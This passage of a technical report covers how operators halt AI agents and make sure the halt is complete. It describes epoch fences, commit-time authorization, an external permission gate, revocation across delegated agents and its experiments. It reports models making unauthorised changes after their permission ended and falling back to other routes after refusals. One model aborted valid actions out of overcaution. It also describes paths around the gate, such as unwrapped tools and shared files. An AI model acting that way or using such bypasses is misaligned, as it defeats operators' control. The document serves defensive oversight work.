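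The epoch number can also go backwards. Suppose the issuer raises the epoch from 7 to 8, crashes, and recovers from a backup made before the halt. It then treats 7 as current again. Sinks that saved their fences still refuse epoch 7, but a sink that fetches the current number from the issuer will accept the old work. A sink can cause the same failure by itself if it keeps its fence only in memory and then restarts.

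Zhu and Wang therefore require the issuer to save the halt and the new epoch together, so that a crash can't leave one saved without the other. They also forbid any recovery procedure from lowering an epoch or removing a fence. Keeping the counter on several machines protects it if one fails, but Kleppmann points out that separate counters can get out of sync. He expects a reliable source of fencing tokens would need a consensus algorithm, a procedure that lets machines agree on a value even when some fail.

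Shajari's prototype has one authority epoch for everything an agent may do on behalf of a particular person or organisation, so changing one trading limit also invalidates unrelated approvals. This is useful in a halt, which is meant to end all of an agent's permissions, but not if the epoch also covers somebody else's work. Zhu and Wang give each source of permission its own epoch. A shared sub-agent can then carry one epoch for the release agent's work and another for the other team's, and the operator can retire only the first. The sinks then have to store more fences.

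Some messages carry no epoch, perhaps because an old program created them or a service dropped the number. A sink can refuse these messages, which may break older software, or accept them, which leaves a way around the epoch check. A company could start by requiring an epoch for its riskiest actions, such as deployments and payments, and extend the requirement as it updates its programs.

If a queue worker forwards an old message with the worker's own current epoch, the request looks new and passes the fence. The worker has to copy the epoch from the message instead, and the message needs a signature so that nobody can change the epoch on the way.

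### Epochs in the worked case

Suppose the release agent's permissions carry epoch 7 when the operator halts it at 14:00:00. The issuer immediately raises the epoch to 8, and every sink has installed its fence by 14:00:02. In those two seconds, the ten sub-agents complete about 20 calls. The table shows how the total depends on which work carries the epoch and when the sinks check it.

| Arrangement | Calls | Deployment | Messages | Scheduled job | Total |
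|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch raised, but no fences | 27,000 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 27,032 |
| Fences, but only the sub-agents' calls carry the epoch | 20 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 52 |
| The messages and the job carry it too | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| The deployment service also checks it at the commit point | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Unlike revoking the sub-agents' tokens, epochs can also stop the messages and the job, because the epoch number is attached to the work. The first message is due at 14:00:10, when the mail server's fence is already in place. The server refuses the message because it carries epoch 7, even though the queue worker's credential is still valid. The scheduled job fails the same way at 15:00.

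A slow fence would change these results. If the mail server installed its fence at 14:00:35, three messages would go out first.

The deployment is harder to stop because its service checked the request while epoch 7 was still current. A fence that checks only incoming requests won't stop it, so the new version goes live at 14:00:05 unless the service checks the epoch again at the commit point.

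## Checking permission at the moment an action takes effect

The release agent's deployment gets past the fence because of a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer.

A second check just before publication shortens the interval between checking and publishing, but a fence can still arrive during it. Once the check has passed, either the fence or the publication can happen first.

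| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| The service checks the epoch, publishes the new version, then installs the fence | Safe. The deployment took effect before the service began refusing the agent's work, and the log can show this. |
| The service checks the epoch, installs the fence, then publishes the new version | Unsafe. The operator has confirmation that the fence is in place, but the halted agent's deployment goes live anyway. |

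The check gives a correct answer both times. To rule out the second order, the service has to make the check and the write atomic, which means that no other change can come between them. If the fence and the record of the live version are in the same database, a lock is enough:

```
begin transaction
    lock the fence
    if request.epoch < fence: refuse
    live version = new version
end transaction and release the lock
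```

If a new fence arrives while the service holds the lock, the service can't install it until the transaction ends, usually a few milliseconds later. The service therefore installs the fence either before the check, which then fails, or after the publication.

Many effects can't be part of such a transaction. A program can check a permission right before it hands an e-mail to another company's mail server, but it can't lock the permission and the other company's server together.

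### The evidence a sink needs

An atomic check covers only the facts the sink checks. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes commit-time authorization, a rule for choosing those facts. At the commit point, the sink should have up to five kinds of evidence for the exact effect it is about to produce. The table applies them to the release agent.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example for a deployment |
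|---|---|---|
| Grant (*g*) | An approval for this effect is in force | The release manager's approval |
| Premises (*P*) | The facts behind the approval are still true | The code hasn't changed since the approval |
| Dependencies (*O*) | Earlier steps have finished | The security scan is complete |
| Binding (*b*) | The request matches what the approval covers | Same version, same server, same settings |
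| Eligibility (*e*) | The route the request took is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled this task |

Every effect needs a grant and a binding, but a company can leave out the other three facts where they don't apply. The services responsible for these facts sign them, so the agent can't make up its own evidence.

One set of evidence forms a justification, *J*, for an effect, *c*. It is valid if it meets eight conditions, where ∧ means "and":

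Valid(*J*, *c*) = Complete(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. The first three apply to the set as a whole. Complete means that no required piece is missing, and Trusted means that each piece comes from a service entitled to supply it. Coherent means that every piece names the same justification. The sink may produce the effect if at least one justification is valid:

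Authorised(*c*) = there is a *J* for which Valid(*J*, *c*) holds

Santos-Grueiro shows why coherence matters using the example of an agent that wants to update a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force, although it was given for version 7.

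Suppose the sink checks each fact separately. It finds a live grant from approval 3 and, in the evidence for approval 4, a correct statement that the ticket is at version 8. Both are genuine and current, so the sink accepts the update, even though no approval in force covers version 8. The sink should have required a single justification to meet every condition, but it checked only that each condition held for some justification. If each piece of evidence has to identify its justification, the sink can detect the mixture and refuse the update. Santos-Grueiro found this failure only in cases he constructed, so it may be rare in practice.

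Because one valid justification is enough, a deployment approved by two managers can go ahead even if one changes their mind. This is sensible for an ordinary withdrawal, but during a halt an operator may revoke only the approval the release agent was using and overlook another that covers the same deployment. A company could avoid this by requiring the agent's current epoch as part of the eligibility evidence. Raising the epoch would then invalidate every justification for the agent's work at once.

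### Reservations between separate services

A sink can't use the lock described above if another service stores the approvals. It could query that service for the current status, but the status might change before the sink writes.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation that the sink can use once. The approval service checks the justification and issues a signed permission for the exact effect. The reservation includes the resource version it applies to, its expiry time, and a random number that identifies it. In a single transaction, the sink checks these details, marks the number as used, and makes the change, so a second attempt with the same reservation fails.

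A reservation is in effect a lease for one action. As with other leases, if an operator revokes the approval after the approval service has issued the reservation, the sink can still use the reservation until it expires. If the reservation has a lifetime of τ (tau) and each clock is within ε of the true time, the effect can come at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, that is 1.02 seconds. Ending permission sooner would require reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a way for the approval service and the sink to commit together.

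Very short reservations can expire before legitimate work finishes. When 16 workers changing different records shared one client program, they almost never used a reservation within 100 milliseconds, because the program took about a third of a second to pass it on. When the same 16 workers each had a separate program, more than 95 percent of attempts met the 100-millisecond limit, and nearly all met a 300-millisecond limit. When all 16 held reservations for the same record, only one succeeded in each round, because its write changed the version that the other 15 reservations named.

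### Approvals that didn't cover the action

Published security flaws show that agent products have failed to check permission when an action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories (vendors' notices of flaws they have fixed) for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In five cases, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, if a user approved a command that ran a script, OpenClaw would still run the command after somebody had rewritten the script. In the case closest to a halt, OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy.

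In the other 12 cases nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command on a different machine. Neither faster revocation nor an atomic check that the approval was in force would have helped, so the sink also has to check that the approval covers the request. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common these flaws are across products.

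A company that judges its agents by whether they finish their tasks may not notice when they act after their permission has been withdrawn. In three τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission immediately before its first change. Without protection, four of the five models he tested still made the change in all three tasks, and the benchmark gave them full marks because it compares only the final database state.

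### Telling the agent that its permission has ended

Santos-Grueiro tested whether a capable model would stop if it learned that its permission had ended. In 18 tasks, an agent had to read information, prepare a change and write it to a service. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. During the task, the approval ended or one of the conditions stopped holding.

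In one version of each task, the agent received no signal. In another, the result of its preparation step came with a notice describing what had changed. In a third, it got no notice but could use a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete and an unauthorised change in place. Each model had 36 runs in each version, but Anthropic's service refused some of the requests to Claude Fable 5, so that model's figures cover only the runs it answered.

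| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Notices worked very well for the three most capable models. The status tool depended on the agent choosing to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet did so in 12, and Qwen never did. Without the tool, the agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes using their ordinary reading tools, but GPT still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

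These results support sending a notice when an operator halts an agent, but not relying on it. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the agent had sent the write together with the preparation request, so the notice came too late. A more capable model would have had the same problem if it had sent both at once. The agents were also told to respect the approval and had no particular reason to ignore a notice. An agent that has misunderstood its task, or is following hidden instructions from a web page, may be less cooperative.

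Models can also be too cautious. In a separate experiment, each model was given a record of a prepared action and had to either commit or abort it. Qwen committed 207 of 215 actions that carried a clear warning that they were no longer valid. GPT committed only 4 of those 215, but it also aborted all 54 valid actions that had no warning. Its stated reason was that the facts needed checking again, which the experiment didn't allow. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that heeds warnings will also carry out valid actions.

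### Refusing the action at the sink

Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, an enforcement program that gathers the evidence and looks for a valid justification. The sink then does the final check together with the write, so a revocation after CommitGate's decision can still block it.

One test used OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs in a software library, ran tests and tried to publish the result to production. In some runs, the release service revoked production approval after the agent had read it. When the service checked only that the code and target were unchanged, it published all 12 versions whose approval had been revoked. All 12 had passed their software tests, so the code itself would not have alerted anyone. When the service also checked the approval, it published none of the revoked versions and allowed all 12 releases whose approval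 was still in force.

After the refusals, the agents in 11 of 12 runs published to a staging server, which is used for trials before release. This was allowed because the release instructions named staging as the fallback and staging had its own approval. During a halt, the same behaviour would be a problem. A refusal ends one attempt, and a persistent agent will probably look for something else it can still do, so the operator has to revoke the fallback's approval too.

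Another test used LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. Its approval feature shows a person the agent's requested action, waits for a decision, and then runs an approved action without checking whether the facts have changed. The model gets no turn between the approval and the action, so it can't intervene. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during this interval in 23 runs with the five models, and LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorised writes. In matching runs with an added check, the software blocked all 28.

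An approval can go out of date without any outside change. All five models sometimes requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval was out of date. LangChain applied the second change in all five cases, and the protected version refused it.

This strictness can also cause unnecessary refusals. The approvals in the test referred to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read led to refusals. A company can avoid some of these refusals by tying the approval only to the relevant fields, but then it has to decide correctly which fields matter.

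The protected sinks let nothing through, but they followed the same rule as the scoring program, which makes the result less impressive. The tests are better evidence that developers can add such a check to existing frameworks without blocking valid work. The check's results depend heavily on the policy, and the tests don't show that a company's own policy will include every important fact. Shu, who developed a competing method, reports that a reimplementation of the approach let through invalid actions in 44.5 percent of cases on another project's attack tests. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink, and that the tests included requirements outside his own.

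Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. CommitGate's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than that of a simpler program applying the same rules. The whole process, including the reservation and the write, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one. For a company that currently makes no such check, more of that total would be new delay, but it would still be short compared with a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds.

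### A gate outside the framework

Commit-time authorization requires changes to each sink, which is difficult if another company runs it. Khan instead places a gate between the agent's tools and the outside world. The gate, SoundGate, runs as a separate program. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it, called a wrapper, asks the gate for permission. It identifies the agent run and gives the action a key, such as "refund for order 118", that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. The gate applies its rules in this order:

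```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if the run is cancelled:            refuse
    if it released this action before:  refuse as a duplicate
    if a person rejected this action:   refuse
    if needs_approval:                  hold until a person decides
    otherwise:                          release
```

The wrapper performs an action only if the gate releases it. While one action waits for approval, the agent can continue with other work, including reading data. Cancelling a run places a fence at the gate, which drops the run's held actions and refuses any it submits later. Because the cancellation comes first in the order, approving an action after the halt has no effect.

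The rule against duplicates works only if each action has its own key and keeps that key when the framework repeats it. If the framework creates a new key for each repeat, the gate can't recognise the repetition. If two different refunds have the same key, the gate refuses the second one. This mistake is easier to discover than a missed duplicate, because a customer doesn't get their money.

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options during an approval pause: make the other branches wait, let their actions through, or have a component outside its schedule clear each action. The gate is such a component, but the argument doesn't prove that it must be a separate program, and Khan accepts that a framework could build one in. He prefers an external gate because it can serve several frameworks and a company can install it without waiting for their developers.

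#### Results with the gate

Khan connected the gate to all six frameworks from his earlier tests and repeated the failures he had found, including effects during approval pauses, repeated actions, and effects after cancellation or timeout. The gate prevented every failure in all five repetitions per framework. In the live tests without the gate, 215 of 1,200 runs had leaked an action during an approval pause, and 121 refunds had gone through in 400 runs with a malicious support ticket. With the gate, none of these runs leaked an action. The frameworks still issued the actions at the wrong time, but the gate blocked them.

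To test whether the gate interfered with ordinary work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail tasks with it and 20 without. The gate released all 20 writes that agents submitted and added about 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a task took more than half a minute. Scores differed on eight tasks, and were higher with the gate on three of them. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible because the gate didn't refuse any writes, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect.

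The Python wrapper takes 22 lines, but finding every tool in a large program that needs one is much more work. If the gate fails, the wrappers have to refuse all actions, which stops every agent that uses the gate.

The gate also leaves part of the original gap open. The wrapper acts after it receives the release, and the gate can't recall a released action, so a thread that pauses at that point can still send an e-mail minutes after the operator has cancelled the run. A sink that checks permission in the same transaction as the write avoids this problem, so a company could use Khan's gate for outside services and atomic checks for sinks it controls.

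### One path around the gate

The gate works only if every path to an effect passes through the component that checks permission, a condition called complete mediation. A single tool without a wrapper can bypass the gate. Khan states this assumption, and his results apply only to actions that go through the gate.

Programmers can look for missing wrappers with an automated scan for direct calls to known tools. The scan can miss tools that the code selects while running, and actions inside third-party libraries. If it misses an unwrapped tool, that tool runs without a permission check and nobody gets a warning.

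The operating system can more reliably force tools to go through the gate. Khan demonstrates two methods on Linux. One runs the tools in an isolated network from which they can reach only the gate. The other loads a small program into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to refuse connections to any address except the gate's. When he repeated the tests of all five Python frameworks in the isolated network, the gate still prevented every failure, and the kernel refused a connection from a tool without a wrapper. Developers who forget a wrapper therefore see an error, instead of unknowingly allowing an unauthorised action.

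Network rules don't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on, or from passing data through a local connection or shared memory. A test tool succeeded through all three routes when Khan left it unrestricted, and through none when he blocked them with additional Linux security features. But each route needs its own restriction, and a tool that gains administrator rights or exploits a kernel flaw may escape them all. Khan hasn't tested equivalent protections on other operating systems.

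Isolating the tools completely also creates a practical difficulty. In Khan's framework tests, the effects were log entries, so they didn't need an outside connection. A real e-mail tool in the same isolated network couldn't send its message even after the gate released it. A program outside the network, much like the gateway that holds an agent's real credentials, would have to send it. This would add work, but it could shorten the time between release and action, because the program that gives permission could send the message itself.

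These restrictions apply only to processes that a company places under them, so a queue worker on another machine needs its own wrapper. As with epochs, the worker has to submit each message under the release agent's run, or the gate will treat the message as unrelated work.

### Proposals for a common standard

Tools and services from different companies need a shared format to make these checks together. Das (2026) proposes one in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft treats a model's tool call as a proposal that has no effect by itself. A protected component checks the proposal and issues a single-use permission, which the component that runs the tool verifies immediately before acting.

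The permission includes a hash of the call's arguments, so permission to refund 12.00 can't authorise a refund of 1,200.00. It also includes the current revocation epoch number and stops working when that number rises. For complete mediation, the draft requires that if an agent could produce the same effect through a web request, a browser, a command line or a file, each route must either enforce the check or be unable to produce the effect. A companion draft, *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), extends the design to payments, stored memory and hardware, and requires a refusal whenever a timeout or network failure prevents verification.

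The first draft's sample code still has the gap it is meant to close. It compares the permission's epoch with the current one before starting the atomic step that uses up the permission and runs the tool, so a halt between the comparison and that step would come too late to stop the tool. Moving the comparison inside the atomic step would fix this for a local database, but the code also assumes that any call to an outside tool can be part of an atomic step, which is often impossible.

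Both drafts are individual submissions by an independent inventor, not standards, and they expire in February and March 2027 unless a newer version replaces them. In its notice on each, the IETF tells readers to cite such documents only as "work in progress". A supplier that claims to follow them is therefore describing its own design choice, and a customer still has to find out how the supplier's product behaves.

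### Commit-time checks in the worked case

Suppose the release agent's request arrives at 13:59:59, and the deployment service immediately gets a reservation from a separate approval service. If the reservation lasts ten seconds, it is still valid when the deployment commits at 14:00:05, and the new version goes live despite the halt. If it lasts one second, the deployment fails, but so would every normal deployment that takes several seconds to prepare. The deployment service should therefore prepare the deployment first and request a short reservation just before it commits. The approval service would refuse it because the halt has already ended the approval.

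Suppose the company uses Khan's gate instead, and the operator cancels the release agent's run there at 14:00:00. The table leaves out actions that the gate had released but the tools had not yet carried out, which could include one call from each of the ten sub-agents.

| Programs that ask the gate | Calls | Deployment | Messages | Scheduled job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sub-agents' tools | 0 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 32 |
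| The queue worker and the scheduler too | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The deployment service too, just before it commits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one sub-agent's tool bypassed the gate and its token still worked, that tool alone could make 2,700 more calls by 14:45. The operator's screen would show the run as cancelled throughout, and the gate's log would have no record of the calls.

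## Delegated, queued and shared work

A fence protects one sink, but an agent's work often passes through several services before it takes effect. An operator could try to confirm a halt by checking each service for work the agent has left there, but can still reach the wrong conclusion even if every check is correct.

In the worked case, the last customer message leaves the queue at 14:05:00 if nobody intervenes. Suppose the mail server receives it one second later. If the operator checks both services half a second after the message leaves, the queue will be empty and the mail server will have nothing from the release agent, but the customer will still get the message. A second check would probably find the message, but in a longer chain of services it might by then be travelling between two others.

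A fence at the mail server would refuse the message if it was in place in time. Fences at every sink would therefore solve the problem, provided the operator knows every sink the work can reach. Somebody has to trace the messages to identify those sinks.

A single service can also report that a permission has been revoked before earlier requests using it have finished. In the Kafka test described earlier, an older request still added its record after every server had applied the permission's deletion. Santos-Grueiro fixed this with a gate that blocks new uses of the revoked permission and reports success only after earlier requests have finished. In a test installation, the gate worked for ordinary writes outside transactions and didn't block unrelated requests. It makes one service's report reliable, but it can't cover messages between services.

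The general problem is distributed termination detection, which means establishing that a computation spread over many machines has finished. The computation has finished only when every process is idle and no message is in transit. Zhu and Wang draw on two classic treatments. Dijkstra and Scholten (1980) covered computations that spread from one starting process. Mattern's (1987) methods count messages, so they work even when messages arrive out of order.

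A halt can be complete while some processes are still active, or incomplete even though all are idle, so Zhu and Wang track one permission and everything that depends on it. They also identify each message individually, because the number sent still equals the number received if one message is lost and another arrives twice.

### Ending one permission across several services

Zhu and Wang call an independent source of permission a root. In the worked case, the release agent's permission is one root and the other team's approval is another. Their protocol ends one root and produces a signed certificate that no listed service can still accept an effect under it. It works as follows:

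1. **Retire the epoch and freeze the lists.** In one transaction, the issuer retires the current epoch and saves two lists. One contains every service the agent's work can reach, and the other contains every outstanding message between those services. If the operator sends the halt command twice, the second command returns the record of the first and doesn't start another halt.
2. **Find the work that depends on the epoch.** Each task, message, timer and credential carries a record of the approval it is using. The halt covers everything that uses the retired epoch, including tasks that don't exist yet because the message that will create them hasn't arrived.
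3. **Install the fences.** The form of a fence depends on the service. A queue checks the epoch of its messages, a scheduler disables timers, and a sink refuses effects.
4. **Account for every message and effect.** Each outstanding message must end in exactly one way: a service accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it passes a deadline that a service enforces. Each effect that a sink accepted before its fence needs the signed receipt described in the section on epochs.
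5. **Combine the signed reports.** Each service scans its records after installing its fence, and signs a report of what it found. A separate program checks that all the reports refer to the same halt and the same lists, and that together they cover every service and message.

When a service accepts a message in step 4, the message usually becomes something else, such as a task. The service has to name that task, which must then be accounted for separately. Otherwise an operator could mark the message as delivered and overlook the work it started.

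Each receipt covers one effect, so nobody can use it to excuse a later one. A successful cancellation doesn't count as an account of the work either. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that set their own subtasks, calling a cancellation "a tombstone, not completion evidence". In that design, cancelling a subtask prevents its future effects but isn't enough to close the whole task.

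The frozen list of messages is complete only if the services register every message before sending it and can't add one under the old epoch after the halt. This probably means contacting a shared record at every handoff, which would slow down ordinary work much as looking up a token on every use does.

Reports can arrive in any order, or more than once, without changing the result. If a service signs two different reports for the same halt, the program records the contradiction and doesn't let the later report replace the earlier one.

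### Three possible verdicts

The program that combines the reports returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that the evidence is complete and no listed sink can accept another effect under the retired epoch.
- **Not quiescent** means that the evidence shows a specific problem, such as a task that is still open, a message with no recorded ending, or an effect that a sink accepted after its fence.
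- **Indeterminate** means that the program has found no such problem but can't rule one out, perhaps because a report is missing or two reports conflict.

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If one service reports an open task and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", so the operator knows there is already something to fix.

A timeout never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". A remote service that stops answering may have no work left, or it may hold a callback that will publish something tomorrow. If the operator sees the same silence in both cases, no program can use that silence to distinguish them. A program that reports success will be wrong if a callback remains, and one that never reports success will fail to confirm a halt that is complete. Zhu and Wang choose the second kind of error because it doesn't lead anyone to rely on a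 halt that hasn't happened.

The same argument applies to a service that works normally but offers no query to show what work remains, no fence to prevent that work from taking effect, no enforced expiry after which it can't run, and no receipt to show how it ended. The verdict then stays indeterminate however long the operator waits. The table shows the evidence Zhu and Wang require for different kinds of work.

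| Kind of work | Evidence needed | What prevents a positive report |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running MCP task | A cancellation receipt, the final status, an account of any work it created, and a fence at the sink | An acknowledgement without proof that the work ended |
| Task delegated through A2A | A final status or a fence's refusal, and a record of tasks passed on | No support for cancellation, or no list of further tasks |
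| Queued message, scheduled job or callback | A fence on new entries, a log without gaps, and a record of how each accepted message ended | A forgotten timer, a gap in the log, or a worker without a fence |
| Reservation | A gate that checks for the halt before the final step, and a receipt showing the outcome | Doubt about whether the final step happened, or a route around the gate |
| Credential | The issuer's record of revocation, a limit on how long services take to apply it, and an account of derived credentials | An unknown derived credential, or a service that relies on a cached answer |

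Few ordinary services are likely to supply all of this today. Neither MCP nor A2A, for example, requires proof that cancelled work has stopped. A company that applied these rules to its existing suppliers would probably often get an "indeterminate" result.

Sometimes a service has a control that the agent's connection doesn't expose. GitHub's API can refuse to merge code changes if they have changed since somebody reviewed them. Santos-Grueiro found that the MCP tool he tested for the same operation had no such option, and in a controlled run it could merge a different version from the one reviewed. Repeatedly checking the current version doesn't prevent this, because it can change after the last check. A company could get a better guarantee from the same supplier by using a different interface.

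### What the certificate depends on

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol never certifies an incomplete halt, but the proof rests on nine assumptions. In plain words, the main ones are:

- Every new or extended permission goes through the issuer, and every effect goes through a sink on the list.
- The list includes every service and route that the agent's work can use.
- Each piece of work carries an accurate record of the approval it uses and of where it came from.
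- Each sink puts its fence and its acceptances in one definite order, and accepts nothing under the old epoch after the fence.
- Each message has a unique number and one recorded ending.
- Nobody can forge the records, and a crash or a restored backup can't remove a fence or bring back an old epoch.

If a listed service can't enumerate its work, the program returns "indeterminate". But if a service is missing from the list or signs a false report, the program can certify a halt while that service is still acting. The list of services is therefore at least as important as the cryptography, and a company has to update it whenever an agent gets a new tool.

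Getting a certificate also requires that the services eventually respond and that the remaining work is finite and eventually ends. If a network failure permanently cuts off one service, the operator may never get a certificate. The operator can still contain the damage in other ways, such as blocking that service's network access, but shouldn't change the verdict as a result.

The proof is informative about the design, but Zhu and Wang's tests involved no outside services. Nobody has yet shown that commercial queues, schedulers and agent platforms can meet all the proof's assumptions at once.

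### Work that two teams have approved

The shared sub-agent in the worked case poses a different problem. Suppose the release agent's permission opened the sub-agent's session, and the other team's approval alone would be enough to keep it open.

Deleting the sub-agent would stop the other team's valid work, which security researchers call over-revocation. If the operator changes nothing, the session still depends on the halted permission.

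Zhu and Wang propose rebinding the session, which means replacing the approval it relies on. The system first checks that the other team's approval is current and sufficient by itself. It then replaces the old approval in one atomic step and issues a single-use receipt. The remaining operation must stay the same, and its possible effects can't widen. The session continues under the other team's epoch, and nothing in it can use the release agent's permission anymore.

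The release agent's own tasks in that session don't qualify, because the other team never approved them, so they end with everything else. If the sub-agent has created further sub-agents, the system has to either cover each one in the same replacement or rebind it separately.

What the system can rebind depends on whether two approvals are alternatives or both required. Zhu and Wang record each sufficient combination as a set. Suppose *A* is the release agent's permission and *B* is the other team's. If either approval is enough, {*A*} and {*B*} are separate sets, and the work can continue under *B* after *A* is retired. If an action needs both, the only set is {*A*, *B*}, and retiring *A* ends the action regardless of what the other team wants.

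*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals* takes a stricter approach. A task keeps the same source of permission when it is handed to another worker, and subtasks with different sources cannot be combined. This makes each task's origin easy to trace, but teams can share less work.

Rebinding deals only with permission. If the operator halted the release agent because an attacker had taken it over, that agent may have passed malicious instructions to the shared sub-agent. The other team's approval would still be valid and rebinding would succeed, but stopping the sub-agent and starting a clean one would be safer.

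### Cascades and single delegations

When there is no record of alternative approvals, the natural way to halt delegated work is a cascade, in which revoking an agent also revokes everything below it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends passing an interruption from a supervisor to its sub-agents. The heartbeat credentials described earlier are one way to build this cascade.

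A cascade works well when each agent has only one source of permission. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) covers agents that have several. It represents delegations as a graph, with an arrow, or edge, from each agent that gives permission to the agent that receives it. An agent may act as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point.

When somebody withdraws a delegation *e* from a graph *G*, the agents that should lose permission are:

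*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some path leads to, and the backslash means "except for". A program finds all the agents that have permission before the withdrawal, finds those that would still have it without the withdrawn delegation, and revokes the permission of agents that appear only in the first set. An agent further down the chain keeps its permission if another path still leads to it.

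Suppose agents A and B have each delegated work to C, and C has delegated some to D. If A withdraws its delegation, a cascade stops both C and D even though B's approval still covers them, while VERA stops neither. A cascade can also miss an agent that should stop. If D belongs to another company and A is C's only source of permission, D should lose its permission too, but a cascade that follows only the first company's records won't reach D.

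#### How often the methods disagree

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several sources of permission. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. A full cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7 percent of cases, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49 percent. The limited cascade missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation. In 320 cases where a shared agent still had another approval, the full cascade revoked it every time and VERA never did.

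VERA's perfect score is expected because its formula defines the right answer. The other figures are more useful, but Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, so the rates may differ in practice. They also examined 47 workflow graphs from 28 applications that other programmers had published, and in 31 of those graphs at least one step had several parents. That suggests sharing is fairly common, although a connection between two steps in a program isn't necessarily a delegation of permission.

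A program that withdraws several delegations at once has to remove all of them from the graph before it calculates which agents stay active. If A and B both withdraw their delegations to C and the program handles each request separately, C may stay active because each calculation still includes the other delegation. In a test with nearly 40,000 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent about 21 percent of the time. This error is especially likely to matter during an emergency, when operators revoke many delegations together.

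#### Checking the result and its limits

Companies can check VERA's result without sharing a central database. The organisation that gives a delegation signs it, and the one that receives it signs a list of all the delegations its agent has accepted. If someone leaves out a valid delegation to make an agent look cut off, the result won't match the signed list. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the affected ones took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed proof took about 464 milliseconds. A service does this once for each revocation, not for every tool call.

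VERA's formula treats any one approval as enough. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for delegating permission to agents, also allows group delegation, which requires approval from several people, such as two out of three. If two of those three withdrew, VERA's formula would keep the agent active because one approval would remain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such rules need a different calculation.

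VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation to services or handle work already under way. It determines which agents still have permission, while Zhu and Wang's protocol establishes whether old work can still take effect. A company with shared agents would need to do both.

### Permissions that narrow with each delegation

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses VERA alongside a system that limits what an agent can delegate in the first place. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives every agent a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions it must not perform (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

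(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The intersection (∩) contains only what both scopes allow, and the union (∪) contains every prohibition from either. A sub-agent can therefore never have broader permissions than its parent. If the release agent may read code, deploy it and write to customers, and a sub-agent's role covers reading code and databases, the sub-agent can only read code.

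Before each action, a gateway outside the model applies six checks. It checks the agent's identity, its scope and budgets, and whether the request belongs to the current task. It also requires a single-use approval for high-impact actions, confirms that it can record the action, and compares the action with the task's stated purpose. When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, budgets can only shrink, and what the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's budgets.

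The prohibited combinations cover actions that are harmless separately. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send e-mail, but doing both could leak the files. Muruaga tested this protection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without the protection, depending on the domain, and in none with it. The protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions and by 13.9 when nobody could.

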